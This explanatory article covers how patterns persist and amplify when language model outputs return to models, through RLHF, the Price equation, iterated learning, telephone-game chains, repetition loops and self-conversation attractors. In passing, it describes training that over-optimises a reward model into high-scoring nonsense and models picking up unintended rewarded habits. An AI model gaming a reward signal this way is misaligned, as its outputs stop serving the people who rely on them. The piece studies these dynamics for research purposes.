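# Selection Pressures in Repeated Generation and Feedback Training: Which Patterns Persist in a Language Model's Outputs

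## How patterns are copied, changed and selected when outputs return to a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it learned from a huge body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of the text they write returns to models as input or training data. A chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input at every later turn of a conversation. Companies train new models on answers that older models wrote, and AI-written web pages end up in later models' training data. A loop is any arrangement in which a model's outputs influence its later outputs. In each pass through the loop, called a round, the model generates text, a person or a program may filter it, and the remaining text goes back to the model to copy or train on.

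Patterns become more or less common as outputs return to a model. A pattern can be anything countable that recurs in outputs, from a single word or metaphor to an opinion, a persona, or the habit of ending every answer with a question. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. The company had rewarded a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and some of the playful answers mentioned goblins and gremlins. The model began to mention goblins more often, although nobody had intended to reward this. Some of its answers were then included in the examples for further training, and the mentions became still more frequent.

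Rewards contributed in that case, but a word can also spread without them. A model may tend to add the word whenever it rewrites text, or the word may, by chance, appear unusually often in a small batch of training examples. These causes have different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

### What carries a pattern into the next round

A pattern's carrier is whatever takes it into the next round. The shortest-lived carrier is the context, the text a model uses as input while it writes. For example, if a chatbot planning a week in Portugal calls a fishing village "a hidden gem" in its first reply, that reply becomes part of the context for the next one. This makes the phrase more likely to appear than it would be in a new chat. The effect ends when the user closes the chat, because the model itself has not changed.

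Training data last longer. A hotel owner pastes the chatbot's description of the village onto a website, a crawler collects the page, and next year's model learns from it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes public text as a whole as a similar loop, in which models draft text, people choose what to publish, ranking and moderation systems determine what is visible, and later models learn from the result.

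The remaining carrier is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how probable each next token is. Suppose a shop updates its customer-service bot every month by training last month's version a little further. If that version habitually signed off with "Happy to help!", the new one starts with the same habit, even when the phrase appears nowhere in the new examples.

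Repeated training often carries both generated text and updated weights from one round to the next, so separating their effects takes a deliberate design. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two mid-sized models on their own text for ten rounds, with 50,000 passages per round. They restarted each model from its original weights every round, so anything that built up over the ten rounds had to be passed on through the text.

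*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, also uses one theory to describe learning in the prompt and learning in the weights. It splits each round into imitation (the model learns from its predecessor's examples), interaction (a task or a filter rules out some results) and transmission (the model writes examples for its successor). From this, Ren, Guo and colleagues derive that repetition amplifies the tendencies a model began with.

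### How feedback training works

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which mostly continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large base model continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then drifts to executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. The developer collects example conversations and adjusts the model's weights so that each successive token of the example answers becomes more probable. This trains the model to imitate the examples without rating answers as better or worse, so it also learns any verbal tics the examples contain.

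Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgement. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. The difference between two scores represents the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88% for the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. These steps repeat, so RLHF is itself a loop in which the weights carry patterns from one round to the next and the reward model filters them.

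Training can score only the answers a model writes. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation word for word. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about forty training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. An all-or-nothing reward cannot reinforce a pattern that never appears, but giving partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem.

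Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers but no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, comparing each answer's probability with its probability before DPO training.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and training that pushes its score far enough can end in text that scores well and reads as nonsense. Most RLHF systems as of 2026 therefore include what Lambert calls the most popular safeguard, a KL penalty (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler). The developer keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that came out of SFT, as a reference. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the answers that the new model writes:

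$$\text{reward} - \beta \log \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the new model}}{\text{probability of the answer under the reference model}}$$

An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a penalty of 2.3β, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. The developer sets β, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. DPO has its own β, which serves the same purpose. The penalty applies to unwanted patterns, such as goblins, as well as to useful changes. It also depends on which model is the reference. If the reference is the previous round's model, the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change over many rounds.

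### Transmission bias, selection and drift

Researchers who study human culture faced the problem of separating causes well before chatbots existed. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each learner picking up a style from five singers of the previous generation. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to forget the surprising turns and fill in something more obvious. In a third, learners preferred the most elaborate singers, but the effect of forgetting outweighed that preference. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the curves look almost identical.

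The forgetting is an example of transmission bias, a systematic change in a pattern during copying or learning that involves no rating. A model shows the same bias when it rewrites a story and replaces an odd detail with a stock phrase. In genetics this bias is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied in the same way whatever it encodes. Nettle argues that content does affect what human learners reproduce. Language models are surely closer to human learners than to DNA in this respect.

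Selection is a change in a pattern's frequency that happens because outputs containing it are kept or rewarded more or less often than others. People can judge outputs explicitly, such as by giving a thumbs-up, or implicitly, such as by pasting one answer into a report and ignoring another.

Drift is the random change in how common a pattern is when each round passes on a finite sample. Riis calculates it for a very simple language model that predicts words from counts. If a word makes up a share *p* of the text, and the next round consists of *M* freshly drawn words, the expected share is still *p*, but the actual share has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. The chance that the word is missing is (1 − *p*)^*M*, which is higher for rarer words. The same calculation applies to whole answers. A metaphor found in one answer in 500 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random batch of 500, and if the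 next model trains only on that batch, the metaphor is lost for good even though nothing selected against it.

Selection requires some texts to have more descendants than others, so repetition alone does not produce it. If a chatbot's traffic doubles, all its phrases appear twice as often, but their relative frequencies stay the same. Selection is also impossible in a chain where each text produces exactly one successor, as in the children's game of telephone, however long the chain runs. All systematic change in such a chain comes from transmission bias.

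Discarding outputs selects among patterns only if the choice of what to discard favours some patterns over others. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of treating a model's text before training the model on it again. They kept everything, kept a random 70%, or kept the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover the content. The random cut adds drift because it shrinks the sample, but only the scored cut selects. Rewards also select nothing if they don't depend on the answers. Clay and colleagues trained models on random numbers in place of scores, and the models still changed. On a broad mix of prompts, their outputs grew more random and their abilities declined, but on a narrow set of problems that a model could often solve already, its results could improve.

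### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later took up evolutionary theory, found a compact way to separate selection from changes in copying. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives, it reads:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

The subscript *i* labels the parent answers, which are those a model wrote in one round. *z*ᵢ is the value of the trait in answer *i*. If the trait is a metaphor, *z*ᵢ is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if it does not. *z̄* is the average of these values, which is the share of answers that contain the metaphor, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that share from this round to the next. *w*ᵢ is the answer's relative fitness, which is its descendants' share of the next round divided by its own share of this one, so fitness averages 1. Δ*z*ᵢ is the average trait value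 of the answer's descendants minus its own value. E is an average over all the parent answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the metaphor tend to have higher fitness.

The covariance is the selection term. The expectation is the transmission term, and a systematic change in copying shows up there.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 20 (2%) contain a certain metaphor. Raters keep 12 of those 20 (60%) and 488 of the other 980 (49.8%), so the metaphor appears in 2.4% of the 500 kept answers. A model trains on those 500 and writes the next batch. If it reproduces the metaphor in 90% of the cases where the training example had it and never adds it elsewhere, the metaphor's expected share of the next batch is 2.16%.

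An answer with the metaphor has fitness 2.4/2 = 1.2, and any other answer has fitness 97.6/98, or about 0.996. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, 0.024, minus the average of *z*, 0.02, so selection adds 0.4 percentage points. The transmission term is 0.02 × 1.2 × (−0.1), a loss of 0.24 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.16 points.

Imperfect copying therefore cancelled more than half of the increase from the raters' preference. If copying had succeeded eight times in ten instead of nine, the share would have fallen to 1.92% despite that preference, as with Nettle's unlucky virtuosi. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the model never introduces the metaphor unprompted. If it did so in only one case in 400, that would offset the entire copying loss at the nine-in-ten rate.

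Chance also affects the metaphor's share. If the next batch has 500 answers, the standard sampling error on a share of 2.16% is about 0.65 percentage points, four times the expected gain. The share would fall in roughly one run in three. Shrinking the error to half the size of the gain would take about 33,000 answers. Chance can hide the effect in a single round of 500 answers, but a metaphor that gains 8% a round (2.16 against 2) doubles its share in about nine rounds if nothing else changes.

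The equation has no separate term for drift. Its two terms, when calculated from what actually happened, include any chance effects in the raters' choices and in the sampling. Gardner removes chance from the selection term by defining fitness as an expectation over all the ways the round might have gone. In practice, that means running the same round several times and averaging the results.

### Exact bookkeeping and loose analogy

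This arithmetic does not depend on biology. The equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it cannot be used on its own to make predictions. Raters may want something else next time, and forecasting their effect on a retrained model requires further assumptions. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the accounting to machine learning. It divides a single update of a model's parameters into a force towards better performance (rescaled by a "metric"), a bias and a noise term, and recovers standard training algorithms as special cases. Frank's bias is a wider category than transmission bias, since it includes the momentum that some algorithms carry over from earlier steps. Frank also states that the result is a way of partitioning change, not a hypothesis about it.

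The evolutionary comparison becomes less exact when we have to define the unit *i*. The toy example used a single answer, but it could also have used each occurrence of the metaphor or each conversation. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses whole trained models and their lineages. On that view, a single training run is like an organism's development, and no selection takes place within it. That seems right for asking why companies keep one family of models and abandon another, but it is too coarse for studying a single pattern such as the goblin metaphor.

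Identifying an answer's parents is harder, because training blends thousands of examples into one set of weights and a new answer descends a little from all of them. Nettle borrows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's line that with too many parents, there are no parents at all. In a conversation, the user and the chatbot take turns influencing each other, so neither is simply the ancestor. DPO adds another difficulty, because a rejected answer pushes the next model away from producing it, but fitness in the Price equation cannot be negative.

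If a loop uses a simple keep-or-drop filter, researchers can measure selection without tracing which outputs descend from which. They measure the pattern's share in everything the model wrote, then in the answers that passed the filter, and then in what the next model writes. The difference between the first two shares is the selection term. The difference between the last two is the combined effect of transmission bias, drift, and other training data.

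### What to ask of a real system

The text that returns to a model may be whole answers, summaries, or only the final version of a piece of work. Riis points out that published text typically contains only the attempt that succeeded, so the failed ones never reach later models. A pattern that appears only in text nobody feeds back can't be copied this way.

The next step is to test whether a phrase still appears in a fresh chat. If it disappears, it was coming from the earlier context. If it persists, it is coming from the weights or from a standing instruction that the developer adds to every chat. When the weights are the source and the next model is trained starting from the current one, deleting the phrase from the next set of training examples may not be enough to remove it.

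The next step is to identify who or what filters the outputs, including filters that people don't think of as ratings, such as a search ranking, a spam detector or a length limit. For each filter, the question is whether outputs with the pattern pass more often than outputs without it. A filter's intended purpose is a poor guide to this, as in the goblin case. Filters that keep the outputs to which the model already assigns the highest probability deserve particular suspicion, because they speed up the loss of diversity. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) confirms this result from earlier work.

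The last thing to check is what enters from outside the loop. The same paper finds that fresh outside data stop the decline that sets in when models learn only from one another's text. Outside material can also enter without being labelled as data. In one of the paper's experiments, a small pretrained model was trained on machine-written text for ten rounds, restarting from its original weights each time. Each round's text was generated from a blank start, so no human writing could enter through the prompts. The results still differed from those expected of a closed chain, and the difference was in the direction expected if outside material were entering. The most likely source is the original weights, which at every restart brought back what the model had learned from human writing in pretraining.

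## Testing which patterns survive copying without training

A transmission chain isolates the effect of copying on a text. A researcher picks a starting text, the seed, and asks a model to rewrite or continue it. The researcher then pastes the result into a new chat with the same instruction and nothing else, and repeats this step with each new result. Nobody rates the texts or retrains the model, and each text has exactly one successor, so any systematic change comes from transmission bias.

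A single chain is hard to interpret. If a cheerful letter is still cheerful after thirty rewrites, the model may copy tone faithfully, or it may make every letter cheerful. The seeds therefore have to differ in tone, because a gloomy letter would stay gloomy in the first case and become more cheerful in the second. Running several chains from each seed shows how much of the outcome is chance.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett called the method serial reproduction in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and unfamiliar details dropped out or turned into familiar ones. In 2001 the linguist Simon Kirby turned the chain into a model of language change called iterated learning. A simulated learner sees some utterances, infers a language that could have produced them, and produces new utterances for the next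 learner. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reports that languages that start with an unrelated word for every meaning become compositional, with parts of an expression standing for parts of its meaning. This happens because of a bottleneck: each learner sees only a sample of the language, and a compositional language can be rebuilt from a few examples.

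However, patterns that are easy to copy can be less useful. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, artificial vocabularies in which words made of random syllables, such as "watopo", stood for combinations of shape, colour and number. Passing the vocabularies from one generation to the next made them easier for the model to learn, but could also make them degenerate, with the same word having several meanings.

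### Why the starting point can stop mattering

Suppose a model's rewrite keeps a certain metaphor with probability 0.9 if the text already has it, and adds it with probability 0.02 if the text does not. Across many chains of rewrites, the share of texts with the metaphor stops changing when as many texts lose it as gain it. If the share is *x*, that means 0.1*x* = 0.02(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.02/0.12, or about 16.7%.

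The share of chains with the metaphor approaches 16.7% wherever the chains start. Each round multiplies the share's distance from 16.7% by 0.88 (1 − 0.1 − 0.02). If every seed has the metaphor, the share is 40% after ten rounds and 16.8% after fifty. If no seed has it, the share is 12% after ten rounds and 16.6% after fifty. Someone who ran only ten rounds could easily conclude that the seed decides the outcome. Individual chains keep gaining and losing the metaphor, on average holding it for ten rounds and then going without it for fifty.

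The formula comes from Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, who also worked out where such probabilities might come from. Their learners are Bayesian, meaning that they combine what they expected beforehand with what they observe. Before hearing anything, each learner gives every possible language *h* a probability P(*h*), the prior. After hearing data *d*, the learner updates it by Bayes' rule:

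$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here P(*d* | *h*) is the probability that a speaker of *h* would produce those data, and P(*d*) is that probability averaged over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner then samples one language from the updated probabilities and speaks it to the next learner, who has the same prior.

Now imagine that at some point in the chain, learners speak each language with exactly its prior probability. The data they produce then occur with probability P(*d*), the denominator in Bayes' rule, and it cancels when we add up the ways in which the next learner could arrive at *h*:

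$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The last step works because the probabilities of everything a speaker of *h* might say add up to one. So once the chain's distribution over languages matches the prior, it stays there. By a standard theorem about Markov chains (processes whose next state depends only on the present one), the distribution also approaches the prior from any start, provided that every language can eventually lead to every other and that the chain does not cycle with a fixed period.

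Intuitively, the prior influences every step of the chain, while the seed is used only at the start. Giving each learner more data slows convergence but doesn't change where the chain ends up. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction on people who learned a relationship between two quantities from one another's answers, and the chains ended where predicted. Chains that include training seem to converge too. Guo and colleagues found that separate runs grew more alike over ten rounds of retraining.

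The result changes if learners always pick the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. Suppose two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, each learner hears one example, and the prior favours the first language by 60 to 40. Learners who draw at random end up speaking the first language 60% of the time. Learners who pick the most probable language end up speaking the first one 95% of the time, because they all choose it whenever the example fits both languages equally well. They would also reach 95% if the prior favoured the first language by only 51 to 49.

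Choosing the best hypothesis can also make a strong bias look weaker than it is. If the two languages agreed on only a tenth of objects, a 90% prior for one language would lead to a 76% share for it. We can therefore infer the size of a bias from the endpoint of a chain only if we know how the learners choose.

### Telephone games with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and Llama 3 in two sizes. All are far less capable than the models of late 2026. They instructed the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Starting from 20 human-written seed texts, they ran five 50-step chains for every combination of seed, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

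They scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a sentiment score from −1 to 1. Difficulty is the Gunning fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of hard words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters.

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues took each combination of model, instruction and property and fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the seed's value:

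$$\text{final} = a + b \times \text{initial}$$

The slope *b* is the fraction of the initial differences between seeds that remains at the end. The attractor's strength is 1 − *b*, and its position is *a*/(1 − *b*), the value that the line maps to itself. For instance, if *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, seeds with positivity −0.5 and 0.5 end at 0.3 and 0.5. The attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8.

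Strength measured this way depends on the length of the chain. With the same copying probabilities, the metaphor in the earlier example would have an attractor strength of 0.72 after ten rounds and above 0.99 after fifty.

Every combination had an attractor, but this is limited evidence because any line with a slope between −1 and 1 produces one. Better evidence is that attractor positions estimated from the first ten steps roughly matched the texts at step fifty, and that the results held up with 100 seeds and with reworded instructions.

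Toxicity had the strongest attractors, falling quickly to nearly zero whatever the seed. Positivity mostly kept its initial spread when the models rephrased, but it moved towards higher values under the two freer instructions. In both Llama models it split into two clusters. The method handles this case badly because a single line can place the attractor between the clusters, where few texts are. Difficulty hardly changed after one pass but changed a great deal over a whole chain. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama shortened texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

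Freer instructions produced stronger attraction, which was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". In the smaller Llama, a higher temperature (a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely) also strengthened attraction for "take inspiration" and "rephrase". Perez and colleagues suggest that both changes let the model vary the text more. This seems right, and it means a chain of strict paraphrases will understate the attraction that occurs when people ask the same model to "write something like this".

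Fine-tuning also moved the attractors. Perez and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of two models and found that the fine-tuned versions settled on shorter but more difficult texts, with stronger attraction for toxicity and weaker attraction for difficulty. A one-step test could miss such differences or reverse them. When the task was to write a text inspired by another, Mistral 7B's first output was less toxic than the smaller Llama's, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

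Repeated rephrasing can settle on an exact sentence as well as on a tone. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news stories 50 times. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token, the chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. One model alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". The convergence theorem has to exclude fixed cycles of this kind.

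When the models instead drew tokens at random, new sentences kept appearing for much longer. Alternating between two models added variety, but some sentences still came back. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, though sentences inside them did.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing often ended in two-step cycles. A researcher who looks only at every tenth text would see the same text each time and mistake such a cycle for a fixed point. The instruction can also prevent convergence. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing can make meanings converge, while repeated negation can make them diverge.

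### Reading out a model's prior

If a chain converges to its learners' prior, researchers can measure that prior by running a chain. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, GPT-4 receives a man's current age and predicts the age at which he will die. If it predicts 80, a program draws a new age at random between 1 and 80 and gives it to GPT-4 in a fresh prompt. GPT-4 supplies only the guesses, and a rule known to the researchers supplies the data. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps.

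In most tasks, the answers resembled people's answers in earlier studies. When asked about coins after seeing ten flips, GPT-4 drifted towards coins that nearly always land the same way up, even though the chains had started with coins that had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs more accurately than people, who tend to guess too long. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains about the future, and the median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

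They checked one of these priors against new data. GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affects a gene, and a Bayesian model with the elicited prior predicted its judgements slightly better than one that treated all strengths as equally likely. The correlation was 0.86 with the elicited prior and 0.85 without it when the protein switched the gene on, and 0.79 and 0.72 when the protein switched the gene off. In the second case, however, the model with the elicited prior had a slightly larger typical error.

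That is modest support for the method, which depends on GPT-4 behaving like a Bayesian agent that samples its answers. Zhu and Griffiths name this as the key assumption. Perez and colleagues chose to estimate attractors partly to avoid assuming that models have priors. The forecasts need particular caution because their chains all started from the same range of years, which ended in 2200. The answers stopped changing, but a different starting range might have led to different dates.

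### When copying exaggerates a bias

Ren and colleagues base their claim that repetition amplifies a model's initial tendencies on a theorem about a chain of learners. The theorem assumes that all the learners have the same prior, and that each one picks the most probable hypothesis before writing new examples for the next. Under these assumptions, after enough rounds, all belief is concentrated on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior. If each round includes a test that rules out some hypotheses, the chain ends on a peak among those that remain. There may be several peaks, so the one the chain ends on can depend on where it starts.

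A second proposition connects this to language models. It treats a model that continues a list of examples as if it first chose the best hypothesis about them, provided that the same model with the same prompt wrote the examples. The result depends heavily on that step, because learners who sampled hypotheses instead would reproduce the prior without exaggerating it. The all-or-nothing outcome is also more extreme than what Griffiths and Kalish found. In their two-language example, learners who choose the best hypothesis still speak the less favoured language about one time in twenty, however long the chain runs.

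The experiments fit the general tendency. In one, models had to infer which of several objects turn on a light, then write new examples for the next round. Ren and colleagues planted a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding a line to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. When the examples contained little evidence about the true rule, five of six versions of the prompt led to near-certainty that the screen does not turn on the light.

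They then added a check on whether each proposed rule explained the eight original examples. The check raised the average number of examples explained by one GPT-3.5 version's final rules from 4.8 to 7.7. It did not reduce the planted bias, which appeared in 70% of final rules without the check and 80% with it. The examples were compatible with the screen being off, so rules containing the bias could still pass the check.

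In another experiment, Ren and colleagues had models invent acronyms from lists of earlier acronyms, and varied how many of the 20 initial examples spelled common words. When four to ten did, the final share of common words in chains of pure imitation was 93% to 98%. When only two did, it was 44%, so the initial examples still had some influence. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the final share was between 22% and 50%.

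### Repetition within a single text

Each step of a transmission chain starts in a fresh chat, so the model's context contains only the latest version of the text. In an ordinary conversation or one long answer, all the earlier versions stay in the context, and a phrase can become more likely to be repeated because it has already appeared several times.

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated a sentence in a model's input up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. After one earlier occurrence, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept climbing with further copies and then levelled off. The effect appeared even for strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that had a higher initial probability. A model tends to write such sentences, especially under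 greedy decoding, and each copy makes another more likely, which explains how a model can end up repeating the same sentence. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

Induction heads are part of the mechanism. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes them as components that find an earlier place in the context that matches the current one and copy what came next. Models also use these heads to learn from examples in a prompt, so removing them to stop repetition would impair that learning. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) adds "repetition neurons", which often act on the output of induction heads and amplify the copying.

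Not every loop starts that way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave small Pythia models 16,000 openings of human-written sentences, and 82% led to repetition under greedy decoding. They compared these natural loops with identical ones induced by putting the phrase in the prompt twice. In the induced loops, the models' confidence in their predictions started low and rose as the copies accumulated. In the natural loops, confidence was high from the start and many attention heads were active at once. Two heads that were active in the induced loops reached full strength in the natural ones only after a couple of repetitions. This suggests that something other than copying starts a natural loop and that copying then helps to sustain it.

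Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute the start of looping in these models to imperfect learning. Suppose a teacher model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student model that cannot tell the correct step from four others spreads the 70% evenly over all five, at 14% each. Restating the fact is now the most probable step, so the student does it every time under greedy decoding. On competition mathematics problems, one small student model looped in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for its teacher. Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping but left the student's answers much longer than the teacher's.

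However, more copies do not always make a word more probable. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a noun up to thirty times and measured its probability at two places. Directly after the block of copies, the probability rose and levelled off, as the earlier work would predict. Inside a new sentence after the block, it typically rose and then fell; in Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after thirty. All 13 models tested showed the decline, though its size varied widely. Thirty copies of a noun in a row are very different from a pet phrase scattered through a conversation, but the result suggests that counting a phrase's past appearances may not be enough to predict its next one.

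### Attraction or selection

Researchers who study culture disagree about why some stories, songs and words last. Cultural attraction theory, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work in the 1980s, starts from the observation that people seldom copy exactly. They rebuild what they heard, and many change it in the same direction, so the forms that last are those that rebuilding tends to produce. Other researchers, including the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, give more weight to selection, because people choose whom and what to copy. Griffiths and Kalish describe the same disagreement about language, with some accounts explaining a language's features by the advantages it gives its speakers and others by how people learn.

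When each text in a chain has only one successor, attraction predicts that different starting texts will converge, while selection predicts no particular direction because nobody chooses between versions. The convergence that Perez and colleagues found therefore supports attraction, but only by showing that copying alone can give change a direction. Their design excluded selection, so it cannot show whether attraction or selection matters more on the open web, where people constantly choose what to pass on.

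Selection can still matter when attractors are strong. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd have argued that if there are several strong attractors, copying sorts variants into a few stable types, and even a weak preference can then determine which type spreads. The two clusters of positivity in the Llama chains look like this sort of case.

A fairer test would have the model write five versions at every step. In one set of chains, the next step would start from a random version, and in the other it would start from the version that raters like best. Changes in the first set would come from attraction and drift, and the difference between the sets would come from selection.

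Copying alone holds the metaphor from earlier at 16.7% of texts. In a large pool, if raters keep texts with the metaphor 20% more often than texts without it, and copying works as before, its share settles at 50%. When the raters stop, the share falls back towards 16.7%, closing 12% of the remaining gap each round.

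## Observing where conversations between models settle

A self-conversation test connects two copies of the same model. A script sends the first copy a short opening message, such as "You have complete freedom", and passes its reply to the second copy as though a user had written it. The second copy's reply goes back to the first, and the exchange continues for a fixed number of turns. No user takes part and the weights stay the same, so patterns can persist from one turn to the next only through the context.

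Each attractor that Perez and colleagues measured depended on both the model and the instruction it was given, such as "continue this text". Two copies of a model in open conversation have almost no instruction, and either can change the subject at any turn. If they still stay on one subject for twenty turns, that shows a kind of stability that a rewriting chain cannot test.

However, the twentieth thank-you follows nineteen others in the context, and those earlier messages may keep the models repeating it. A researcher can test this by deleting all but the last message and checking whether the next reply is still a thank-you. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect by treating a conversation as a Markov chain and measuring how consistently a model stays in a given state.

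### From bliss to failed goodbyes

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's tests of the model. In 90% to 100% of test conversations, two copies of the model soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-empty messages about silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns, 96 times on average. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

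Anthropic reports that 90% to 100% of conversations included talk of consciousness, but says only that "most" included spiritual themes. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share that reach bliss at about 100%, which is higher than Anthropic's report supports. Anthropic's average of 15 spiral emojis per conversation is also skewed by a single conversation that contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

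Opus 4 also reached bliss in automated audits that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions did so within 50 turns. When Anthropic let two copies end their conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically had not reached bliss.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers several generations of Claude, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%), typically about its own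 experience. The fall from 72% to under 5% depends partly on how topics were labelled, since another reader might well count a model's uncertainty about its own experience as a discussion of consciousness.

The endings changed more clearly. The bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Most of Sonnet 4.6's conversations (66%) and Opus 4.6's (57%) ended with the copies exchanging single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended up in a coherent but circular discussion of why they could not stop. In one, a copy promised to let the other have the last word, the other thanked it and made the same promise, and the next message was a turtle emoji.

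The set-up was the same for every model, so whether a conversation settles into bliss depends on something that changed between Claude's generations, and not just on how long two chatbots talk.

### Seven models and twenty controversial topics

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined debates instead of free conversation. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and tuition-free college, first against copies of themselves ("self-play") and then against each other ("mixed play"). The researchers converted each message into 384 numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar coordinates. They then adjusted the numbers for topic and followed each conversation's path to its endpoint.

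Self-play conversations generally drifted from debate to agreement. The average agreement score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, and rebuttals became rarer. Apart from this drift, the endpoints depended more on the model than on the topic, though they clustered only loosely by model. A standard clustering score, also from −1 to 1, was 0.07 when the researchers grouped endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic.

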